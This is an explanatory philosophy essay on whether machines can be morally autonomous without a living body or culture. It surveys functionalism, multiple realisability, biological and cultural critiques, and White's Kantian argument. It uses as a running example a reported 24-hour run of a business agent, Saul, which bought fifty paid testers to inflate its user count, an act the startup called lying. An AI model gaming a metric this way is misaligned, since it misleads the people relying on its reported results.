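# Can a machine be autonomous without a living body and a culture? The dispute between functionalists and their critics

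## What is being asked: autonomy, constitution and necessity

Autonomy means self-government. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and White recounts in *Autonomous Reboot* that it first applied to cities and states that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant later applied the idea to individual people. Engineers now use the word for cars, drones and computer programs, and philosophers disagree about whether it can mean the same thing there. Much of the disagreement concerns a living body and an upbringing in a culture, which people have and machines so far lack.

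Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run of a software agent, a program that acts through tools such as a browser and a bank account. The startup called the agent Saul and gave it a Mac mini, an email address, $350 and a small iPhone app to sell. Its one instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Saul edited the app's code, looked for places to advertise, and ran into bot detectors. In the last twelve hours it changed the price six times. It also sent users many emails and spent $99.50 on fifty paid testers to increase the user count. By the end, the app had 66 users, up from 61, and no new revenue.

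It is no longer unusual for an AI agent to work for a day without direction. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports that a coding agent worked on a design tool for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in November 2026 the model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. People call these systems autonomous, which could mean any of three things.

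### Three senses of autonomy

Engineering autonomy means operating for long periods without human direction. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, explains this sense in terms of control. A governor controls a machine, as the Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine, and a self-governing machine controls itself or some part of its own activity. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not follow from an agent's capability. For example, Bottleneck Labs could have made the agent less autonomous by requiring a human to approve every email, without making the model any less capable.

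How long a machine runs unattended is, alone, a poor measure of its autonomy. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years with nobody near it, and no one would rank it above Saul. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, would class the thermostat as merely automatic because it has one fixed task, learns nothing and behaves predictably. They use "autonomous" for a machine that works without constant supervision, learns, adapts to its surroundings and pursues fairly general goals. Their scale ends with a machine that develops its own final goals, which they call full autonomy and regarded as entirely hypothetical. Saul falls short of full autonomy because, although it thought of using paid testers itself, the goal they served came from the prompt.

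Engineering autonomy therefore comes in degrees, along more than one dimension. Wheeler takes up an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who asks how far an agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on and revise them. Artefacts can have all these properties. Wheeler still finds the list incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent would also have to form its own life-plan and change it in the light of experience.

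A system has constitutive autonomy when it produces and maintains the parts and processes that make it up. This self-production is called autopoiesis. In a bacterium, for example, metabolism turns nutrients into the molecules of the membrane, among other things, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together and lets in what they need. The chemicals would disperse without the membrane, which would itself decay if metabolism stopped renewing it. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, a thesis on the origin of cells, distinguishes this constitutive dimension of autonomy from a behavioural one.

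Saul had nothing of the kind. Partway through the run, the Chrome browser used up all the application memory on the Mac mini, the operating system eventually restarted, and the agent lost three hours. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the log that the agent had detected the memory leak. Giving a machine limbs does not change this. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that three Figure AI robots sorted more than 28,000 packages over more than 24 hours without human control. When one of them develops a fault, it leaves the floor for maintenance and another takes its place, whereas a bacterium has to maintain itself.

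Moral autonomy is governing oneself by principles one recognises as one's own. Pianca and Santucci quote Kant's description of the will as "a law to itself". White compares this to a monarch who makes the law and answers to no outside authority, except that in moral autonomy the ruler and the subject are the same person. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, in which conduct comes from outside the agent's reason, from habit, compulsion or someone else's orders. People who worry about autonomous weapons have a very different sense of the word in mind. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* even argues that, in a sense with deep roots in ethics, an autonomous machine is necessarily an ethical one.

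Something can have some of these three properties without the others. The thermostat has a little engineering autonomy, but it makes none of its own parts and has no principles. The bacterium makes its own parts but has no principles either. It acts without direction, but nobody gave it a job. Saul resembles the thermostat but has a vastly wider range of action. A healthy adult ordinarily has all three properties. A hospital patient whose nurses decide when she eats, sleeps and moves has almost no engineering autonomy, but she can still refuse a treatment on principle.

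None of these cases is an example of moral autonomy without constitutive autonomy, and nobody has produced an undisputed one. A machine that governed itself by its own principles would be the first, so the dispute is about whether that combination is possible. Wheeler remarks in a footnote that the connection between the biological and ethical notions of autonomy still needs working out. Anyone who argues from "not alive" to "not morally autonomous" has to explain that connection.

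### Acting on a principle

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. The philosophical term is broader than the everyday "intentional" because it covers beliefs, fears and memories as well as intentions.

Moral autonomy seems to require intentionality. For Kant, a rational agent can act on a conception of law, whereas a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any conception of it. White makes acting on such a conception the mark of autonomous action. Suppose two shopkeepers never overcharge a child. The first uses a till that fixes every price, and she gives the matter no thought. The second could cheat but refrains because it would be unfair. An observer who saw only the receipts could not tell the shopkeepers apart. But a principle helps to produce the second shopkeeper's conduct,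 and it can do so only if some state of hers is about fairness, and about this sale as a case of it. She can also misapply the principle, which a stone cannot do with gravity. A system without intentionality could therefore conform to moral rules, perhaps without a single lapse, but could not govern itself by them.

The doubtful step is that the agent must *represent* the principle. People of good character often act well without reciting any rule, and an Aristotelian would say this is better. But such a person still notices that the child is easy to cheat, and that noticing is about something. So the argument establishes a need for intentionality in the broad sense, but leaves open whether the agent must hold the principle in anything like the form of a sentence.

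Saul's log contained a plan to buy testers to inflate the numbers. A human reader takes those words to be about testers, but it is much less clear whether they were about anything for the agent itself. Whether Saul literally "lied", as the startup put it, depends on the answer.

### Constitution and necessity

Critics of machine autonomy often hold that a living body, or a life among other people, is part of what autonomy consists in. This is a claim about constitution, the relation between a thing or capacity and what makes it up, and it goes beyond a claim about causes. A jeweller causes a gold ring to exist, but the gold constitutes it, so the ring can outlast the jeweller but not the gold. Many things, such as sleep and schooling, help to cause or support a person's self-government. The critic has to show that life or culture constitutes autonomy as the gold constitutes the ring. White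 reports a claim of this type from Tom Ziemke, who holds that robots lack the material constitution they would need to emerge as autonomous in the full sense.

A claim about what constitutes autonomy can be true without excluding machines. This ring is made of gold, but another ring could be made of silver. To exclude machines, the critic must also claim that nothing else could constitute autonomy, which is a claim about necessity. Something is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, and contingent if it is so but could have been otherwise. A widow must have had a spouse who died. If she lives in a flat, that is contingent, and it would still be contingent if every widow in the world lived in one.

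Every being that we know to be morally autonomous has been alive and has grown up among others. This does not settle whether life and upbringing are part of what autonomy is, as having a dead spouse is part of being a widow, or only happen to accompany it, as living in a flat would if every widow happened to live in one. Looking at more people will not help, since all of them are alive and grew up among others. Only an argument about what autonomy is, or a case with one of these features but not the other, could tell the two possibilities apart.

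The claim that machines cannot be autonomous could mean three things. It could mean that autonomous machines are impossible in any circumstances, as a married bachelor is. It could mean that the laws of nature rule them out, as they rule out a signal faster than light, though a universe with different laws might allow them. Or it could mean only that they are beyond present technology, as a town on Mars is.

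Each of these claims needs different evidence. Showing that something is impossible in any circumstances requires examining what the thing is. Showing that nature forbids it requires physics, chemistry or biology. Claims about present technology rest on the record of what engineers have built, and they go out of date. Pianca and Santucci wrote that artificial agents worked only in specialised domains and so could not form a general picture of the world. Since then, Hindustan Times reports, Claude Fable 5.2, the model behind the eight-day operating system, has also outperformed most purpose-built systems on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that artificial agents work only in specialised domains, but it does not refute the view that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be autonomous.

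Groff and Symons (2023) rightly ask whether a machine could, in principle, make wise judgement calls as Aristotle understood them, regardless of how sophisticated current technology is. Saul's blocked accounts and crashed computer therefore have no bearing on their question.

### The exchange between White and Lassiter

A 2022 exchange in the journal *AI & Society* brings these distinctions together. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens had argued in 2009 that building a moral agent to Kant's specification would itself violate Kant's ethics. Jeffrey White replied that such artificial agents are possible and that people should welcome them. In *Could a robot flirt?*, a response to White, Charles Lassiter (2022) reads him as strongly committed to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Lassiter thinks there is good reason to resist that view in 4E cognition, a family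 of theories on which thinking involves the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. He proposes instead that machines count as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to their actions with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The dispute is about whether the right inner organisation is enough for moral autonomy, not about what existing robots can do.

Does the lack of a living body and of an upbringing in a culture make moral autonomy impossible for a machine in any circumstances, or is this lack a contingent difference between machines and people that could change?

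Philosophers have offered four main answers. Functionalists say that lacking a living body or a culture does not matter in itself, since a machine with the right organisation would be autonomous whatever it was made of. The biological answer is that only a living thing, which has to keep itself in existence, has aims of its own to govern. The cultural answer is that a person comes to be through shared practices, language and norms, and that a machine outside them has no principles of its own. Lassiter's answer is that a machine's autonomy depends on whether people come to treat it as someone they can resent or thank.

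## The functionalist case: minds defined by what they do

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which consists of what brings the state about, what it does, and how it interacts with other states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, compares mental words with the names of engine parts. A carburettor is whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture on to be burnt, whether it is made of brass or plastic. If "belief" is a word of this kind, whether a machine can believe something depends on how its parts affect one another, and the lack of flesh does not by itself rule out belief.

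Functionalism developed in opposition to two older theories. Behaviourists equated a mental state with a tendency to respond to certain stimuli with certain behaviour. Identity theorists equated each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, as chemists equate water with H2O. Functionalists agree with identity theorists that mental states are real inner causes of behaviour, but they do not think that a state counts as pain because of the chemistry of nerves.

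### A machine with two states

Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its best-known early form in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967). He proposed that pain is a "functional state" of a whole organism, and he explained the term with a machine table, which gives the output and next state for every combination of state and input. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates such a table with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

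| | Machine in state S1 | Machine in state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel goes in** | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| **Dime goes in** | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine goes into S2. If she now adds a dime, she has paid fifteen cents, so she gets a Coke and a nickel in change. If she had put the same dime in first, she would have got a Coke and no change, because the machine would still have been in S1.

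The table contains nothing about S1 and S2 except these connections. In one machine, S2 might be a raised lever. In another it might be an electric charge, or a clerk behind the panel who remembers that somebody has paid five cents. It is even possible to define S1 without naming it. A machine is in S1 if it has two states, A and B, such that:

- in A, a nickel produces nothing and leads to B, and a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in A;
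- in B, a nickel produces a Coke and leads to A, and a dime produces a Coke and a nickel and leads to A;
- the machine is now in A.

This definition refers to coins and Cokes but not to levers or electric charges. It covers what the machine would do as well as what it does. If every customer pays with a dime, the machine never leaves S1, but it counts as being in S1 partly because a nickel would have sent it to S2.

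Block suggests, as a crude picture, thinking of S1 as the desire for a dime and S2 as the desire for a nickel, though no functionalist thinks a vending machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that a creature with a mind has an enormously larger table, and that each of its mental states is one of the states in that table. Putnam let the entries be probabilities, since creatures do not always respond in the same way. He thought a creature capable of pain would need something like preferences, an ability to learn, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. In his view, it is in pain when those sensors send it inputs that rank very low in its preferences.

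### Defining "believes it will rain"

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, starts from what everybody knows about the mind instead of from a machine table. He imagines a detective in a country house who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective's story includes Y setting a time bomb in the attic and X giving Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but they can work out what the names mean from the story, because X is whoever did the things it attributes to X. If Plum turns out to have done those things, then X is Plum. Lewis thinks that "belief", "desire" and "pain" get their meanings in the same way, from platitudes about what causes mental states and what they cause.

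A behaviourist might define the belief that it will rain as a tendency to take an umbrella. But a man who enjoys getting wet can believe that it will rain and leave his umbrella at home. People take umbrellas because of the belief together with a desire to stay dry. That desire, in turn, leads people to take umbrellas only if they believe that it will rain, so neither state has a definition in terms of behaviour alone. Lewis's solution is to define them all at once, as with the two states of the vending machine. Here is a very small theory:

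1. Dark clouds and forecasts of rain tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. The belief that it will rain, the desire to stay dry and the belief that umbrellas keep people dry together tend to make a person take an umbrella.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire for a healthy garden together tend to make a person leave the watering can in the shed.

Now replace the mental terms with letters: *b* for the belief that it will rain, *d* for the desire to stay dry, *u* for the belief about umbrellas and *g* for the desire for a healthy garden. The words for clouds, forecasts, umbrellas and watering cans stay, because they describe inputs and outputs. Call the result T(*b*, *d*, *u*, *g*). With ∃ for "there is", the definition is:

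*x* believes that it will rain if and only if ∃*b* ∃*d* ∃*u* ∃*g* [T(*b*, *d*, *u*, *g*) and *x* is in *b*].

In other words, there are four states that have the causes and effects in the list, and *x* is in the one that dark clouds cause. The right-hand side contains no mental words, so the definition is not circular.

The theory is much too small to distinguish wanting to stay dry from believing that umbrellas work, because *d* and *u* play exactly the same role in it. A further platitude, that people who want to stay dry run for shelter when it rains, would separate the two. Functionalists like Lewis expect the full set of platitudes to give every mental state a role of its own. Block doubts this, because people recognise tastes and sensations whose causes and effects hardly anyone knows, and no platitude distinguishes one of these from another. Because some platitudes are false, Lewis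 requires only that most of them be true. Block points out that this makes it even harder to separate states that share most of their platitudes.

Lewis treats belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers. He therefore does not need a separate definition for each possible belief, though there are as many possible beliefs as propositions.

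Putnam takes the functional definition of pain to pick out the functional state itself, whereas Lewis takes it to pick out whatever occupies the functional role. Lewis expects this to be a neural state in human beings but allows that it may be something else in other organisms. On either view, a machine has a belief if something in it plays the role that defines belief.

### From octopuses to machines

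Multiple realisability is the claim that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. Putnam used it against the identity theory, and his argument, with hunger as the example, goes as follows:

1. If hunger is a kind of brain state, every hungry creature is in that brain state.
2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. The physical and chemical state that goes with hunger in mammals differs from the one in octopuses.
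4. So hunger is not a kind of brain state.

One such case would be enough, because identity theorists made their claim about every psychological state. Putnam thought such a case overwhelmingly probable, though he saw how the third premise could fail. Octopuses and mammals evolved eyes of virtually the same structure from different kinds of cells, and perhaps they also evolved the same physical basis for hunger. An identity theorist could instead count "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single brain state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

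The argument shows only what hunger is not, so to reach functionalism, Putnam added that we recognise hunger in other species by their behaviour. Similar behaviour is a much stronger reason to suspect similar organisation than similar chemistry, so organisation is more likely to be what hungry animals share. Block distrusts this kind of inference to the best explanation because it works only if at least one of the available explanations is adequate, and he suspects that behaviourism, the identity theory and functionalism all have fatal flaws.

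According to functionalism, a being has a given belief if and only if one of its states plays the role of that belief. Whether a state plays that role depends on its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. The material a being is made of therefore matters only if it affects those causes, effects and relations. A machine's being made of silicon would rule out belief only if silicon parts could not be connected in the required way.

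This does not show that anyone can connect them that way. Like a rat, an octopus is alive and has nerve cells, so the step from rat to octopus is much shorter than the step from octopus to laptop.

What holds for material also holds for upbringing, with one exception. Block imagines a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of a person who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate may have an equally vivid impression of a bar mitzvah, but he does not remember one, because he never had one. Block concludes that functionalism cannot cover states such as remembering and knowing, which depend on facts outside the person. But suppose that the original also keeps his promises on principle. The duplicate would keep his for the same reasons and in the same circumstances, and a functionalist would say that he holds the principle too, although nobody taught it to him. On this view, people usually acquire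 their principles through their upbringing, but the upbringing is not part of what it is to hold them. White draws on Kant to reach a related conclusion about bodies.

### Functionalism without the computer

In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini distinguishes functionalism from computationalism. Functionalists say that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything with an equivalent organisation. Computationalists say that this organisation is computational. Computational functionalists hold both views, and their slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. Functionalism is easy to confuse with the claim that the mind is a computer program because Putnam took his machine table from the theory of computing.

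Either functionalism or computationalism could be true without the other. A carburettor is defined by its function but does not compute anything. The roles that make up a mind might likewise involve chemical concentrations and bodily rhythms rather than the manipulation of symbols. Someone could also hold that the brain computes but that a mind is identical with the living tissue that does the computing. Piccinini criticises Paul Churchland for arguing that functionalism is false because the brain is a network and works nothing like a classical computer. That would count against one theory of how the brain computes, which functionalists need not accept.

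In 1960 Putnam compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because in both cases a state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. He did not conclude that mental states are machine states until 1967. By then he also thought that everything is an automaton of this sort under some description. Piccinini objects that the thesis then doesn't distinguish minds from other things, since a stomach would be computational in the same sense.

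A critic of the computer analogy can therefore still be a functionalist. John Searle directed his Chinese room argument against the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. A functionalist can agree that it is not enough, and also require that the system's states have real causal connections with rain, umbrellas and other people.

### Too many minds or too few

Block argues that functionalists cannot avoid ascribing minds either too freely or too sparingly. He imagines an artificial human body with no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to the people of China, whom he puts at a billion, and satellites overhead display a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each citizen does the small job specified by one box of a machine table that describes you. For example, when the letter is G and a particular input arrives, one citizen sends a particular output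 and changes the letter to M. For an hour, the nation and the body together have your functional organisation.

A functionalist who relies on such a table must say that the system has your mental states, including any pain you would be in. Block finds this absurd, and he calls theories that ascribe minds so freely "liberal". He does not think the system's slowness matters, because we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

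Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature capable of feeling pain has no parts that are themselves organised to feel pain. A swarm of bees, for example, would not count as a single creature in pain. Block replies by imagining a distant region of space where tiny people fly ships the size of elementary particles and exactly imitate the behaviour of ordinary matter. You settle there, eat and breathe, and within a few years your body consists mostly of their ships. Block thinks that you would still feel pain. If so, the fact that the nation's parts have minds does not by itself show that the nation cannot feel pain.

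The example is a much stronger objection to functionalism about pain than to functionalism about belief. Block's doubt is mainly about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. It seems possible for two people to be functionally identical even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. It is much harder to imagine two functionally identical people, one of whom believes it will rain while the other believes it will stay dry. Block accepts this, and even allows that a system run by little men could have beliefs and memories if our whole psychology were true of it. His concession is important for a machine's moral autonomy because moral autonomy requires states that are about fairness or promises. It would matter less if acting on a principle also required feeling guilt or sympathy.

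Functionalists can avoid liberalism by demanding a closer match with human beings. They might replace Lewis's platitudes with the detailed roles that scientific psychologists discover. In response, Block imagines Martians who trade with us, read our novels and study our philosophy journals, but whose underlying psychology differs from ours as much as it could. Perhaps they rely on memory where we rely on computation. Concluding from this difference that the Martians have no beliefs would be "chauvinist", Block's term for denying minds to beings that have them.

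The same difficulty affects the descriptions of inputs and outputs. A definition that mentions arms and legs excludes intelligent snakes, and one that mentions nerve impulses excludes machines. But if the definition mentions only numbered inputs and outputs, a rich enough eccentric could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits had the same structure as his mind, and Bolivia would then qualify as having beliefs. Block doubts that any description can avoid being either too narrow or too broad. He presents this as a problem for functionalists to solve, not as a refutation.

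The dilemma is less serious if functionalists can define different mental states at different levels of detail. The belief that it will rain may have a role loose enough for states of people, Martians and some machines to fill, while the role of a dull ache may be much more specific. Functionalists still have to exclude the Bolivian economy, most naturally by requiring that a belief about rain have some causal connection with rain.

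### Do different materials ever play the same role?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisability is as obviously true as most philosophers have assumed. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, they ask what it takes for two things to be the same in kind and yet relevantly different. A digital watch and an analogue watch meet both conditions. Both are watches, but they keep time by different mechanisms, and a jeweller would repair them differently. They also differ more than watches of one type ordinarily do. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths are too similar to qualify, and an hourglass is not enough like a watch.

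Polger and Shapiro apply this standard to three types of evidence that philosophers commonly cite: the brain's ability to reorganise itself, artificial intelligence, and similar abilities that evolved separately. They find that the evidence often fails to meet it. They conclude that some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and that others may have several realisations.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reports an argument by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale about the level of detail used to compare minds and brains. Putnam's claim that an octopus and a person can both be in pain describes their mental states roughly, and their brains also have much in common when described equally roughly. A finer description shows that the brains differ, but the two pains probably differ too when described that finely. Putnam's third premise looks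 secure partly because he described the mind roughly and the brain finely.

For machines, this means that producing the same answers as a person is not enough. A chess computer may announce its moves on a screen or through a loudspeaker, as Cao notes, but only because we can translate between the two. Being able to present an answer in any medium does not show that the process behind it can run in any medium.

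Cao also argues that a thing's function limits what it can be made of. A working saw can't be made of butter, and the brain's work is far more complicated than cutting wood. Neurons do more than pass electrical pulses to one another. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide diffuses through nearby tissue, and cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. All this has to happen at the right speed, so Cao is wary of thought experiments in which engineers replace neurons with chips one by one.

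These facts give functionalists a new reply to Block's nation of China example. Block stipulated that the citizens would reproduce your functional organisation. If that organisation includes the brain's chemistry, people with radios probably cannot reproduce it, and the example no longer shows that functionalists must ascribe a mind to the nation. Cao makes this reply about similar imaginary minds. But if functional roles are this detailed, they may exclude nearly everything that is not a brain.

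### Roles for soft and precarious materials

Fine-grained functionalists accept that the details of living matter are part of the functional role that defines a mind. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* tries to explain subjective experience through thinking that is part of a living body's metabolism. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) summarises his reasons. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell gets its work done by nudging this random motion in useful directions, rather than controlling it as an engineer controls a circuit. Its handling of information is also tied to its metabolism. According to Godfrey-Smith, a robot might learn and perceive in a coarse sense, but its fine-grained activity would have almost nothing in common with ours.

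Harrison and colleagues take this as advice for engineers. They want robots made of soft materials whose parts convert energy into motion themselves, and whose bodies can fail unless the robot maintains them. They illustrate what they mean by active parts with the pattern of hexagons that can form when a thin layer of liquid is heated evenly from below. The pattern is orderly, but the molecules are passive, and heat at the boundary drives all their motion. In a living cell, thousands of molecular motors drive the motion from within. Harrison and colleagues say that any matter would do if it could sustain the right organisation, and insist that they are not claiming a special status for carbon.

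Such matter may already exist. Brunet and Halina argue in *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) that some molecular machines, which operate at the scale of the molecular storm, already meet Godfrey-Smith's criteria. Harrison and colleagues answer that running ordinary software on a computer with molecular parts would change the hardware without resolving the difficulty.

A fine-grained functionalist and a biological critic may both deny that a laptop has a mind, but their positions still differ. If a machine made of some unknown material matched us in every relevant process, down to the level of metabolism, the fine-grained functionalist would have to say that it has a mind like ours. An anti-functionalist could still deny this.

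Schweizer, in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, comes close to saying so about conscious experience, though not about belief. He points out that seeing a red dot takes a measurable length of time, whereas the steps of an abstract program have no duration until a physical device carries them out. He concludes that the felt quality of the experience must depend on the device. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks abstract programs produce experiences, but it is weaker against a functionalist who, like Cao, includes speed and physical causes in the functional role.

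Cao acknowledges that a functionalist and an identity theorist might agree, for different reasons, about which actual systems have minds. They would then disagree only about merely possible systems, but that disagreement matters here because the question is whether a living body and a culture are necessary for autonomy. If the fine-grained functionalists are right, the laws of nature may prevent silicon from supporting a mind like ours. But that would be a limitation of silicon, and a different material might not have it.

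The difference would disappear if functionalists included every fact about human biology in the role. To avoid this, they need a reason to think that each detail they include matters to the mental state in question. Such reasons are easy to find for moods, which hormones affect directly, but hard to find for the belief that it will rain, since a creature with no nitric oxide could satisfy a much longer version of Lewis's definition. Cao doubts that other materials could realise the mind as a whole, but is agnostic or even optimistic about specific abilities in restricted conditions, and counts some artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternative realisations of them.

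### Beliefs and goals in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents such as Saul, have made the choice between coarse and fine roles practical. *Questioning Computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a growing movement in philosophy away from coarse-grained functionalism, and suggests that it may partly be a reaction to language models, as people try to say what the models seem to lack. Anyone who accepted coarse roles until machines began to play them should have a reason for changing their mind other than disliking the result. Cao's reason comes from neuroscience, but it applies better to a whole human mind than to a single belief about the weather.

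The case for ascribing beliefs to a language model can start from a simple theory of what it is to believe that it will rain. Suppose an assistant with access to somebody's calendar reads a forecast of rain. It moves a picnic indoors, adds an umbrella to the packing list and turns off the garden sprinklers. If the forecast caused a single state that combined with the user's wishes to produce all three actions, that state would play much of the role of a belief that it will rain.

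Saul's purchase of paid testers has the same structure, with an instruction, a plan in the log and then an action that carried out the plan. If a person did this, we would explain it by a goal and a belief about how to achieve it. Saul's repeated price changes also resemble what people do when they want something and their first attempts fail.

Behaviour like this is evidence, but it is not enough on its own. Philosophers have imagined a machine, called Blockhead after Block, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an immense stored list. It could talk like someone who believes it will rain without having any inner state that combines with its goals as a belief does. To find out whether Saul differs from Blockhead, one would have to know whether the plan in the log helped cause the purchase or merely accompanied it.

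An experimenter could test this by changing the state and seeing what else changes. If Saul's plan was a cause of the purchase, changing the plan to describe testers as useless should prevent the purchase. If the calendar assistant has a belief about rain, changing the state that represents it should affect the picnic, the packing list and the sprinklers all together. Researchers can record and alter the internal activity of a language model far more freely than that of a brain, so the functional question is in some ways easier to investigate in machines. The answer may be a matter of degree. An assistant that moved the picnic indoors but packed only for sunshine would have at most part of the belief, though people are not always consistent either.

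Block says that if psychologists discovered that remembering something consists in having stored a sentence that expresses it, we might have reason to say that even a system run by little men has memories. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that writes itself a note about last week's prices and consults it before setting new ones. A paper notebook would not qualify, because it never uses what is written in it.

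These arguments do not settle whether a machine could be conscious. Schweizer treats beliefs and desires as high-level states of a computational system but denies that the felt qualities of experience depend on computation. Someone who agrees with him can say that a language model has beliefs but feels nothing. The arguments also do not settle whether the model's states are about rain in their own right or only derive that meaning from people's interpretation, though Daniel Dennett has argued that human meanings are derived too.

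A goal can function as a goal even if it did not originate with the agent. The goal in Saul's prompt may have guided its actions as effectively as one it had chosen itself. Moral autonomy requires more, since the agent has to recognise its principles as its own. A functionalist will try to describe this recognition as a further functional role. The agent would need to be able to examine a principle, weigh it against others, give it up for a reason, and hold to it when ordered otherwise. Saul chose how to pursue its goal, but a system with these abilities could also refuse the goal.

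## White's Kantian argument that the kind of body does not matter

The ability to refuse a goal is central to a challenge that Ryan Tonkens put to machine ethics in 2009. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build artificial moral agents, machines that can act rightly or wrongly rather than merely cause good or harm. Tonkens concluded that engineers who built such a machine to Kant's specification would fail whether or not it worked. White answered him in a preprint of *Autonomous Reboot*, and in 2022 published the argument as two articles, one on Aristotle and one on Kant. The article on Kant keeps the preprint's boldest claim, that machine ethicists are obliged, not just permitted, to aim at a Kantian machine.

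### Tonkens's dilemma

For Kant, human moral agents are rational and free, and they can give in to desires that conflict with the moral law. Tonkens thinks that people who build moral machines want a robot that always acts ethically and will therefore give it rules it cannot break. In his example, a military robot could not hold its fire once it had received sound orders to shoot. Even if such a robot never did anything wrong, it would have no moral autonomy.

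Suppose instead that engineers built a machine that was free. Tonkens argues that they would violate two formulations of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. One forbids treating a rational being merely as a means. Engineers want artificial moral agents for human purposes, so in Tonkens's view they would be treating the machine as a tool from the moment they thought of it. The other formulation tells people to act only on maxims, or personal policies, that they could will as universal laws. Tonkens finds it hypocritical to hold a machine to rules that forbade anyone to make it. A machine that followed Kant's principles would have to regard its own existence as a moral wrong. It would also be entitled to rights and standing like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant.

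*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The moral law can be an "ought" for a robot only if the robot is capable of immoral behaviour. We cannot morally want to build such a robot, so we can only want one that simulates morality.

Tonkens's dilemma does not show that a free machine is impossible. The military robot lacks freedom because its makers did not want it to have any, and the objection that engineers would be using a free machine as a tool applies only if they have built one.

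That complaint is also weaker than it looks, because Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. Farming couples have often had children partly to help with the harvest, and whether they wronged those children depended on how they treated them. White gives a similar reply that appeals to conscience, which he thinks Tonkens neglects. He thinks that if engineers make the machine in good conscience and leave it free to live as an end in itself, they do not violate the categorical imperative and the machine has no reason to be disgusted with itself. An engineer who built a free machine and then gave it Saul's instruction, to do nothing but grow a business, would not meet this condition.

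White also draws on a 1974 argument by Laszlo Versenyi, who started from the same two formulations as Tonkens and drew the opposite conclusion. Versenyi held that a moral agent is an end in itself whether it has a human body or a machine's. He thought morality requires us to pursue moral ends, which need not be specifically human. If we can further them by building moral robots, we would neglect one of our natural gifts by declining to build any, and nobody can will such neglect as a universal law.

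Versenyi's claim that we have a duty to build robots overstates what Kant requires. The duty to develop one's talents is an imperfect duty, so people may choose which talents to develop. Someone who could have been a violinist does no wrong by becoming a vet. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, apply the universal-law test and find that it is permissible even to prevent robots from becoming moral agents, since we can will a world in which everyone does so. Even if Versenyi is wrong about the duty to build robots, the kind of body could still be irrelevant, as Versenyi holds. White tries to explain why it is irrelevant.

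### The argument in steps

White's discussion takes in cell membranes, Aristotle and Heidegger, but the main line of argument is as follows:

1. An autonomous agent gives laws to itself as a member of a "kingdom of ends". This is Kant's name for an ideal community whose members all make the laws, all obey them, and never treat anyone merely as a means.
2. To govern itself in this way, an agent needs inclinations that can conflict with its duty, and a conscience that registers the conflict.
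3. A living body supplies such inclinations, because it has to maintain itself and therefore has needs.
4. Something without flesh could also have needs that conflict with its duty, and a conscience.
5. So a machine with the right organisation could be autonomous.
6. Autonomy is the basis of dignity, so people would owe such a machine moral standing.

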